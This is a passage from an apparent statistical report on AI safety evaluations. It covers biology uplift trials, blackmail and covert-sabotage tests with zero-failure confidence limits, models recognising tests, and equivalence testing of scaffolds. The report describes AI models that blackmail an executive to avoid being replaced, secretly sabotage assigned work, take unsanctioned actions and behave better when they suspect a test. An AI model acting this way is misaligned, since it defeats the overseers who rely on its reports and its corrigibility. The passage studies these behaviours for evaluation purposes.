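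Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, because the result makes large uplift less likely but is little evidence for or against a doubling.

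### Newer evidence

The trial's result applies to the models of mid-2025. METR counted four new leading models that came out during the trial, and many more have come out since.

Another trial from February 2026 did find clear uplift on computer-based biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). For the core sequence in the laboratory, the approximate interval for the odds ratio is 0.2 to 3.0, which overlaps slightly with the interval for the tests. AI probably helped novices less in the laboratory than on the tests, which would fit the usual explanation that practical work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the kind people gain only by doing something.

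But researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that bad advice was also a problem (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They went back to the trial's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks and looked at the step of choosing materials and a method for the DNA task, which needs no manual skill. Under the original scoring, 56 participants with AI made the right choice, but only 12 of them completed the task. According to the notebooks, just 29 had used a combination that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from these 29, the success rate at the practical stage was 41%, not 21%. Poor laboratory skills may therefore have been less of an obstacle than the first analysis suggested.

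Rodriguez and colleagues treat the absence of uplift as a fact to explain, both in their title and in their statement that the models "failed to uplift" participants, but the trial did not establish that uplift was absent. Their analysis does give a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current models. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and concluded that future trials could find more uplift.

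Hindustan Times reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. If novices find the tasks just as hard, a repeat of the same size will have the same weakness. After learning the first results, the forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in one in 2030. If the true rates were 11% with AI and 6.6% without, a trial with 77 people in each group would have only about a one-in-four chance of a significant result.

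## Blackmail tests in which newer Claude models scored zero

The laboratory trial had too few successes to show much about a doubling. In some AI safety tests the harmful behaviour never occurs, but even that does not show that the developer has removed it. The confidence interval for the behaviour's rate still has an upper limit above zero, and that limit applies only to the situations tested.

Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* is the best-known example. Researchers gave 16 AI models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the assistant that day. In the main version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. The researchers removed the honest alternatives, so that blackmail looked like the model's only way to protect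 its goal. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs.

Eleven months later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on this evaluation and "the models never engage in blackmail". A footnote lists six models with a score of 0: Mythos Preview, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and three versions of Opus (4.5, 4.6 and 4.7). Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly before Haiku 4.5, scored "well under 1%, but not quite 0".

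Journalists turned this into an elimination claim. In *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, Thubron (2026) reported Anthropic as saying that it had "completely eliminated" the blackmailing. In *Anthropic finds answer*, Bölling wrote that the problem was "now considered solved" and that the models no longer blackmail "in any case". Anthropic is more cautious at the end of its own post, where it acknowledges that its auditing methods cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take "catastrophic autonomous action". In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical version of the post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) add that the 0% for Opus 4.5 describes its performance on the current set of tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation.

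Newer Claude models clearly improved on the test. Even if a newer model had only 100 runs of the same scenario, the 95% interval for a fall from 96% to 0% would be about 89 to 98 percentage points. Few safety measures in this report have such strong evidence of a reduction. How much blackmail remains, and in which situations, is still uncertain.

### An upper limit when nothing has happened

The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work when no failures are observed. It uses the observed failure rate to calculate the interval's width, so a rate of zero gives a width of zero. Even after a single run without a failure, the interval would be 0% to 0%, although one run can't show that the true rate is zero.

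A better method starts from the chance of seeing no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each run is clean with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which a completely clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean runs, this is 2.95%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

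There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

The formula gives a one-sided limit, because all of the permitted 5% error is at the upper end. Most intervals in this report are two-sided and allow 2.5% at each end. To match them, we replace 0.05 with 0.025, and the shortcut becomes 3.7/n.

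A third option is the Wilson interval, whose upper limit is the true rate p that lies exactly 1.96 standard errors above the observed rate of zero. The standard error at a true rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n), so p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for p gives 3.84/(n + 3.84).

| Clean runs | One-sided limit | Rule of three | Two-sided exact limit | Wilson limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
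| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.71% | 0.73% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.38% |

The choice of method matters much less than the number of runs, provided that researchers say which method they used.

Anthropic's post does not give the number of runs behind the six zeros, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit for any of them. Sonnet 4.5 scored above zero but below 1%, which is possible only with more than 100 runs. If the other models had at least as many, their one-sided upper limits are below 3%. With 1,000 runs each, the limits would be 0.3%. Scores of zero would then still be consistent with a blackmail rate of up to 0.3%, or up to 30 expected cases at a company whose email assistants faced 10,000 situations like the one in the test.

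The missing number of runs also affects the comparison between Sonnet 4.5 and the models with perfect scores. Suppose each model had 500 runs and Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in one of them. Its two-sided interval would run from 0.005% to 1.11%, and the interval for a model with no failures would run from 0% to 0.74%. These ranges mostly overlap, and a single run could be the only difference between a model whose rate is described as "not quite 0" and one said to "never" blackmail.

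### Ten models with 20 clean runs each

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from July 2026, does give its counts. It tested models from several companies in new simulations. In one of these, the researchers ran each of 12 models 20 times and counted the runs with covert sabotage, in which the model secretly changed the work it had been given. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and the other ten models in none.

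For each of those ten models, the upper limit is 13.9% one-sided, or 16.8% with the two-sided exact method. Twenty runs are easily enough to distinguish them from Gemini, whose rate was 55%. But a model that sabotaged its work in 1 of every 20 runs would still have a 36% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs, and one with a rate of 1 in 100 would have an 82% chance. The counts also don't show that Kimi is worse than the ten. Its interval of 0.1% to 24.9% covers nearly all of the 0% to 16.8% interval for a model with no observed sabotage. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but are too few to rank models.

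Pooling the ten clean records gives zero in 200 runs and a one-sided upper limit of about 1.5%, compared with 13.9% for each model alone. The lower figure limits only the *average* rate of the ten models. Suppose that nine of them never sabotage anything and the tenth does so 13.9% of the time. The chance of 200 clean runs is then the chance that the tenth model has 20 clean runs, which is 5%. The average rate is 1.39%, within the pooled limit, even though the tenth model's rate is ten times as high.

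Pooling the ten models' results makes less sense than pooling the crash counts for right turns on red, where each study estimated the effect of the same change in the law. The ten models come from five companies that train them differently, and we have no good reason to assume they share a rate. If we add the two models outside the group, the total is 12 cases of sabotage in 240 runs, or 5%, which poorly describes Gemini at 55% and perhaps all the others too. We also chose the ten models because they had no failures, which makes the pooled record look better than it would if we had chosen them in advance.

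Someone who wants to use one of these models therefore needs the upper limit for that model. Lowering the limit to 1.5% would take about 200 runs of that model.

The result also depends on what the researchers counted. Opus 4.6 committed no covert sabotage in its 20 runs, but in 13 of them it interfered without permission and told the team. For a reader concerned with any unauthorised interference, the relevant count is 13 of 20.

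### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur worked out what a test with no failures can establish, depending on the number of prompts. Her main example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 will pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

A clean result is also weak evidence that a developer has reduced such a rate. If a safety measure halved the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the chance of a clean result would rise from 59% to 77%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore still give the higher one a probability of about 44% after a clean result.

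Kaur argues just as firmly against dismissing these tests, because they work well for common harms. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 200 as at 1 in 100, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. A developer needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of passing a model with the higher rate below 5%, and seven of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed have at least that many.

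A harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts. Meeting the same 5% standard takes 2,995 prompts for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for a rate of 1 in 10,000, while the largest collection in the review had 2,100. A developer can set a useful upper limit on the rate of a common harm, such as rude answers, in an afternoon. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for a harm that would be disastrous even at 1 in 100,000, because larger tests of this type would not be feasible.

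She correctly writes that at a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure, but both results favour the lower rate. A model with a rate of 1 in 100 should fail about five of the 520 prompts, so a single failure favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. At 1 in 1,000, however, one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

Developers can also learn more from each run by making the test harder to pass. Kaur gives an invented example of a skilled attacker who tries many approaches, adapting each to the model's last answer. Suppose this attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The attacker is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. One failure therefore provides as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response provide that the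 rate of harm is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the attacker also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, failure is only 1.5 times as likely against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. Evaluators therefore have to try the attack on a model they know to be unsafe and on one they believe to be acceptable, and Kaur notes that laboratories rarely report how often their methods succeed on the unsafe one.

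The blackmail scenario has such a comparison, because Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. A model that behaved like Opus 4 would avoid blackmail in only 4% of runs, so a few runs without it are enough to show that the newer models respond differently to this scenario. More runs of the same scenario can't show whether they would behave well in others.

### What the limit covers

All the limits so far concern *sampling error*, the chance that a few runs misrepresent how a model would behave over many runs of the same test. More runs reduce sampling error but do not change the test's *scope*, the situations and behaviours it covers.

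The 2025 study shows how much the scope of a confidence limit can matter. In one version of the scenario, the model faced replacement but had no conflict of goals with the company. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in about 0 of its 100 runs, which gives a two-sided upper limit of 3.6%. In the main version, which added a goal and a conflict over it, the same model blackmailed 80% of the time. The 3.6% limit was correct for the first version but did not predict the rate in the second. Llama 4 Maverick scored zero on both, but Anthropic found that a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

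The researchers had also developed the scenarios by trial and error on Opus 4 and an older model, Sonnet 3.6, rewriting the prompts to make those two misbehave more often. This probably explains part of the 96%. The newer models scored zero on prompts tuned to their predecessors, and a similar search aimed at a newer model might find prompts that make it misbehave too. Lynch and colleagues likewise warned that a low rate in their simulations may only mean that they had not found the version most likely to make that model fail.

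Running the same scenario many times does not increase the number of scenarios tested. Anthropic's expanded tests were many variants of three scenarios: blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. If these were a random sample of the situations that might tempt a model into serious wrongdoing, and a model either always or never misbehaved in a given situation, the sample size would be three, however many thousands of runs the researchers made. The formula would then give 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, as the upper limit on the share of such situations in which the model would misbehave. This is an extreme case, and the three scenarios were not a random sample. They were chosen because they are unusually tempting, which makes good behaviour in them more impressive. But the example shows why 0.3% would be far too low a limit to quote for tempting situations in general.

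Even within one scenario, a count of blackmail can leave out other harmful acts, much as the main outcome in the saxagliptin trial left out heart failure. In one 2025 run, Sonnet 3.6 told the executive's wife about his affair in a message disguised as an automatic alert, but did not blackmail him.

*From 8B to frontier*, an independent study posted on the forum LessWrong, gives some support to the recent scores. It tested 22 models in three scenarios (blackmail, espionage and murder) under five sets of instructions. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took harmful actions at rates of 0% to 1% under every set, including one that said no human would review the model's actions. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 100% in the simulated murder, so the scenarios can still elicit harmful actions from some recent models. The study widens the range of conditions in which the Claude models have behaved well, although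 its scenarios closely resemble the original ones.

Results from less similar tests are worse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a later model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test.

### Training on the test

Training a model on situations like those in a test can lower its score without making it much safer. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the blackmail test and trained Sonnet 4 on answers in which an assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Average misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to 15%. Training on answers in which the assistant also reasoned about ethics lowered it to 3%, and a larger set of these answers lowered it to about 1%.

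However, this training brought no comparable improvement on a separate, broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it. The released models fit this pattern. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of this kind, scored close to zero for blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models in situations far from its training. Judged only by their blackmail scores, these models would have seemed almost equally safe.

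The researchers then tried training material much less like the test. In these conversations a *user* faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives advice. A set one twenty-eighth as large improved results on the blackmail-style tests just as much, and this time the model also did better on the broader assessment. These results are much better evidence of a general change, because the model had to apply what it had learned to situations it had not practised.

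Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the advice conversations reduced misbehaviour "to zero". But they later say that one step in preparing the conversations cut it 19-fold from 19%, which implies that about 1% remained.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, and only Haiku 4.5 is among the six models with perfect scores. The training data for more recent models may include descriptions of the blackmail study, which received wide coverage. Anthropic acknowledges in the footnote that this may have affected the newer results, but does not estimate by how much. As a result, none of the six scores may reflect how a model would respond to an unfamiliar temptation.

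### Recognising the test

A model may also behave better because it has worked out that it is being tested. In the 2025 study, researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before acting. Across 500 runs, it said the situation was real in 107 and a test in 324. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called a test. Anthropic cautioned that what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behaviour. Still, a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that tests can underestimate how often a model would misbehave outside them.

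Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Willison, withheld the full results of the expanded tests. The model had often remarked in all three scenarios that it was being tested, and Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the tests to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. In a post seven months later, the company counted the same model's score as the first in an unbroken run of perfect results. The two statements are compatible, since a model can score zero on a test that its developer considers unrepresentative, but readers of the later post needed to know about the earlier doubt.

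A later model, Mythos Preview, raises a similar concern. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown, the kind of situation the blackmail test simulates.

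Recognising the test probably does not explain the zeros on its own. If a newer model identified every run as a test and otherwise behaved like Opus 4, it should blackmail about 6.5% of the time, and its chance of completing 100 runs without blackmail would be only about 0.1%. Something else must also have improved, or the newer models must respond more strongly than Opus 4 did when they suspect a test. Models that suspect a test do not always behave better, either. In the July 2026 simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged its work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8, although Lynch and colleagues note that these numbers are too small to show much.

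If recognition does hide some misbehaviour, extra runs of the same tests will not reveal it. Ten thousand clean runs would lower the upper limit to 0.03%, but that limit would apply only to situations the model can recognise as a test just as easily. Researchers would learn more from fewer runs in a scenario that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

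## An AI study that tested for equivalence

The FDA told drug companies in advance how much extra risk it would tolerate from a diabetes drug. AI safety researchers rarely set such a limit, but Gringras (2026) did in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The study tested whether language models become less safe inside a *scaffold*, software that takes a model through extra steps before it answers. Many products use scaffolds, but developers usually measure safety on models that answer directly. Before collecting the data, Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points. A scaffold would count as equivalent to direct use only if the data ruled out a larger change in either direction.

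Six models from different companies answered up to 2,617 questions directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A set of sycophancy questions tests whether a model adopts its user's opinions, and XSTest/OR-Bench tests whether it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful.

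In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the model may then revise it. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into smaller ones, has the model answer them separately, and combines the answers.

The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when used directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent and 68.6% with map-reduce. Part of the 7.3-point fall with map-reduce comes from the test itself, because the smaller questions that map-reduce creates usually lost the multiple-choice options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none.

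### Two tests and one interval

Researchers use an ordinary significance test to try to reject a difference of zero, and an equivalence test to try to reject every difference at least as large as the margin. They usually test for equivalence with a pair of *one-sided tests*, a method that the online statistics textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces to drug research.

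For ReAct, the unrounded estimate is a fall of about 0.75 points, with a standard error of about 0.27. Gringras can reject the hypothesis that the scaffold lowers safety by 2 points or more, because the estimate is 1.25 points, or about 4.6 standard errors, above −2, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires only 1.645. The estimate is also 2.75 points, or about ten standard errors, below +2, so Gringras can reject the hypothesis that the scaffold raises safety by 2 points or more. Both rejections are needed to conclude that the true change is between −2 and +2.

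The two tests need no correction for multiple testing. The true change cannot be both below −2 and above +2, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer more quickly. It extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so its lower end is above −2 exactly when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above −2, which is the condition for passing the test against −2. The same reasoning applies to the upper end and +2. Both tests therefore succeed whenever the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for multi-agent, so each passes both tests. The stricter 95% intervals, −1.2 to −0.2 and −1.5 to −0.2, also lie inside the margin.

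### Four possible results

A contrast can be significant or not, and equivalent or not. The study has an example of each combination.

| Result | Example | Change in safety, in points | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, equivalent | ReAct, all benchmarks | −0.8 (90% interval −1.19 to −0.30) | Safety fell, by less than the margin |
| Non-significant, equivalent | ReAct on BBQ | −0.2 (90% interval −0.72 to +0.31) | Any change is smaller than the margin |
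| Significant, not equivalent | Map-reduce, all benchmarks | −7.3 (95% interval −8.1 to −6.4) | Safety fell, by more than the margin |
| Non-significant, not equivalent | Map-reduce on sycophancy | +0.2 (90% interval −1.54 to +2.07) | Inconclusive |

The interval for map-reduce on sycophancy includes changes larger than the margin, even though it covers zero. ReAct has a statistically significant harm, but its interval shows that the harm is small on average. Someone who looked only at significance would therefore worry about ReAct and wrongly rule out a problem with map-reduce.

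Passing an equivalence test also does not justify claiming that a harm has been eliminated. The textbook chapter advises researchers to state the range they tested, rather than write that an effect is absent or that two groups are "similar". For ReAct, that would mean saying that the scaffold changed average safety by less than 2 points.

### What the averages hid

Gringras also tested each scaffold on each benchmark. The table gives the change in points, with 90% intervals.

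| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) | +2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | +4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3) | +6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

Only four of the 12 contrasts were equivalent: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and multi-agent on XSTest/OR-Bench. In six of the other eight, the whole interval lies outside the margin, so they failed because the scaffold clearly changed safety by more than 2 points, not because of a lack of data. Some of those changes were improvements, which also count against equivalence. Eight of the 12 pass a non-inferiority test with the same margin, which checks only for harm.

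The small average falls for ReAct and multi-agent therefore hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. Nearly all of ReAct's fall comes from XSTest/OR-Bench. For multi-agent, gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of a large fall on BBQ. That result depends on how many questions each benchmark has. BBQ supplies 31% of them. If it had supplied half, the multi-agent average would have fallen by about 2.6 points, which is outside the margin.

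Even the score on a single benchmark can combine opposite changes. With multi-agent, the models did slightly better on BBQ questions where the passage doesn't give the answer and the correct response is "cannot tell". On questions that the passage does answer, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic seems to have made them too cautious rather than more prejudiced. Map-reduce raised the XSTest/OR-Bench score, partly because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

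The most extreme case is map-reduce on sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted its user's opinion in 49.0% of answers when used directly but in only 32.2% with the scaffold, a fall of 16.8 points. Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models changed by between −4.2 and +3.3 points, and the average change across all five was close to zero. With about a tenth more questions and the same results, map-reduce would have passed the equivalence test on this benchmark, which would have been correct for the average but badly misleading for anyone using Opus.

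An interaction test, like the one in the rofecoxib trial, can reveal this problem. In this study, the test overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds affect every model's sycophancy equally.

The same problem affects the two overall results that passed. Three of the six models changed by more than 2 points under ReAct, and three did under multi-agent. If we treat the six models as a sample from a larger population and calculate the 90% interval from the spread between them, it runs from −2.4 to +0.9 for ReAct and from −3.2 to +1.6 for multi-agent. Neither interval fits inside the margin. Gringras showed equivalence for the average of these six models on this mix of questions, but not for models in general, so a developer using a different model would have to test it.

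### How many answers an equivalence test needs

Equivalence tests with narrow margins need a lot of data. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time, with or without a scaffold. As in the calculation for the diabetes trials, the margin has to cover the scatter of the estimates (1.28 standard errors) plus half the width of the interval (now 1.645 standard errors), for a total of 2.93 standard errors. This gives an 80% chance of passing rather than 90%, because the test can now fail if the estimate is too far from zero in either direction.

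With n independent answers in each condition, the standard error is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/n). Setting 2.93 of these equal to 2 percentage points gives:

n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 2.93² / 0.02², or about 3,900

Each cell in the study, meaning one model on one benchmark with one scaffold, has only about 500 to 800 answers, depending on the benchmark. If we treat the answers as independent, the 90% interval extends 3.1 points either side of the estimate with 500 answers per condition, and 2.5 points with 800. Under the same assumption, a cell with fewer than about 1,200 answers per condition would fail the equivalence test even if the measured difference were exactly zero. Gringras calculated that a cell of 500 has an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the fall is about 5.8 points or more.

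The table gives the number of independent answers needed per condition for other margins and safety rates, again to have an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference.

| Safe answers | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42,800 | 10,700 | 4,800 | 1,700 |
| 90% | 15,400 | 3,900 | 1,700 | 620 |
| 99% | 1,700 | 420 | 190 | 70 |

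Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers required. The bottom row requires relatively few answers, but its 2-point margin at 99% safety would allow the failure rate to triple, from 1% to 3%. The formula is also rough in that row because there are so few failures.

A small true effect also makes the test harder to pass. If the scaffold really lowered safety from 90% to 89%, a study with a 2-point margin would need about 11,600 answers per condition, three times as many as if the scaffold had no effect. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* therefore warns researchers not to plan for a true effect of zero if they have good reason to expect a small one.

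### Repeated use of the same questions

Gringras combined about 15,000 answers per condition, far more than 3,900, but the answers are not independent. Up to six models answered each question in four ways, so one question could supply as many as 24 answers.

Reusing the same questions affects the standard error in two opposite ways. Several models tend to get the same hard question wrong, so six answers to one question provide less information than answers to six different questions. An analysis that ignores this gives intervals that are too narrow. But each question appears with and without the scaffold, so much of its difficulty cancels out when we subtract one rate from the other. Ignoring that makes the intervals too wide.

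A *clustered* interval allows for both. Gringras used the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 2,617 questions at random from the original set. Some questions are drawn several times and others not at all, but all the answers to a question stay together. The computer calculates the change in safety for the new set and repeats the process 2,000 times. The 90% interval covers the middle 90% of the results.

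| Scaffold | 95% interval, answers treated as independent | 95% interval, clustered by question |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −1.7 to +0.2 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | −1.8 to +0.1 | −1.5 to −0.2 |

Both effects are non-significant in the middle column and significant in the last one. They also become non-significant without Claude Opus 4.6, which Gringras left out as a check because it had helped build the test software. The equivalence result is steadier, since both 90% intervals are inside the margin even when we treat the answers as independent (−1.6 to +0.1 and −1.7 to −0.03).

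Clustering made these intervals narrower, but it can also widen them. In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked five models ten factual questions about AI, with and without multiple-choice options. The models gave 100 answers in each format and got 77 right with options and 76 without. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +11 points. The clustered interval is wider, from −16 to +15, because the experiment had only ten different questions. Gringras called the difference non-significant and added that the data did not establish equivalence.

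Running the same test repeatedly creates a similar problem. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether AI agents with access to software tools take forbidden actions, such as looking up confidential patient records. They ran each version of each scenario three times and analysed the runs as if they were independent. If the three runs always gave the same result, the true standard error would be √3 (about 1.7) times the reported one. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge the problem and checked their results using one run per version. Of 16 significant differences between sets of instructions, 13 remained significant.

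They also interpreted two non-significant results differently, although the samples were the same size. Blocking forbidden actions did not detectably deter the models from attempting them, but the study could reliably detect only changes of 10 to 13 points or more. The researchers rightly concluded that they had found no deterrent effect, "not that deterrence is definitively absent". But when silent monitoring made no significant difference, they wrote that this "confirms" that monitoring does not change behaviour. That claim is almost certainly true because the models received exactly the same input with and without monitoring, and the test adds very little evidence for it.

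### A faster way to generate text

Researchers need far fewer questions when two versions of a system answer them nearly identically. The number required depends on how often an answer switches between safe and unsafe from one version to the other. Testing for equivalence within a 2-point margin takes about 3,200 independent pairs of answers if 15% switch, which is close to the overall share in Gringras's study, but about 430 if only 2% switch.

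*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) used a 3-point equivalence margin to study speculative decoding, a method of speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes the next few words, and a larger target model checks them. The concern is that an unsafe draft model could get harmful text past the target model. Kadadekar tested the method at temperature zero, where a model always chooses its most probable next word.

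Of the main experiment's 27 comparisons between the target model alone and the target with a draft, 25 passed. The other two involved general knowledge tests on which Kadadekar reports perfect scores in both conditions. The usual formula for the interval fails when no answers vary, as it did for the blackmail scores of zero. A Wilson-type interval would extend no more than about 1.3 points either way, so both comparisons would pass.

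The 25 passes need more scrutiny. Kadadekar reports a smallest detectable effect of 7.4 to 8.3 points for each comparison. Dividing by 2.8 gives a standard error of at least 2.6 points, so a 90% interval would extend at least 4.3 points each way, which is too wide to fit inside a 3-point margin. The passes make sense only if the analysis accounted for how rarely the paired answers differed.

With the stricter of two checking methods, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (91%) matched character for character, and ten of the others changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Even as a share of only the 1,404 answers to safety questions, those ten come to 0.7%, with an upper confidence limit of about 1.3%. This is much better evidence of safety than the list of passes.

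Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original draft. When it was paired with the target model, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the original draft. Theory predicts this, because at temperature zero the target should accept only the words it would have chosen itself. The experiment shows that the software matched the theory, at least in the configuration tested.

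The equivalence test matters more in another experiment, which changed how the computer rounds numbers. This time only 36% to 53% of the outputs stayed identical, depending on the models. Kadadekar marked all nine safety comparisons as passing, but at least three cannot have passed. In one of these, the score on a test of resistance to *jailbreaks* (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) rose from 40.8% to 43.5%, a difference of 2.7 points. For this comparison to pass, the upper half of the 90% interval would have to be narrower than 0.3 points.

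This would take about 147,000 independent answers in each condition. The jailbreak test had 120 prompts and at most seven answers to each. Even if all 840 answers were independent and every change went in the same direction, the interval would reach about 3.6 points. Two comparisons on TruthfulQA, with differences of 2.3 and 2.4 points, fail for the same reason. The labels seem to be based on whether the estimate was inside the margin, but equivalence requires the whole interval to be inside it.

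Kadadekar suggests that developers could skip a separate safety check before using speculative decoding at temperature zero. The identical outputs support this only for the software and models tested, and only at that temperature. Kadadekar makes no claim about higher temperatures, where the output is partly random.

### Who should set the margin

Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and noted that this is smaller than the gap between the best and worst models on every benchmark. That comparison is a weak justification, because a large gap between models does not make a small loss of safety harmless.

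The same 2-point margin also allows a larger relative increase in failures when the failure rate is lower. When the models answered directly, they failed about 24% of the time, so 2 points would be 8% more failures. On BBQ, where they failed 9% of the time, it would be 22% more. The FDA avoided this problem by stating its limits for diabetes drugs as ratios.

One way to choose a margin is to compare costs with benefits. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of a treatment for eye irritation that costs $20 a year. If people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of irritation, any effect smaller than half a day a year is too small to matter. A company could choose a margin for a scaffold in the same way. At a million requests a day like those in the benchmarks, a 2-point fall means 20,000 more failures a day, and the company would have to decide whether the scaffold's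 benefits justify them.

The company gets most of the benefits, while its users and other people bear much of the harm. It also has an incentive to choose a wide margin, which is easier to meet and cheaper to test. For serious harms, a regulator or another body that does not profit from the product should therefore set the margin, as the FDA did after taking public advice. For routine comparisons between versions of a system, researchers can probably set their own margin if they register and explain it.

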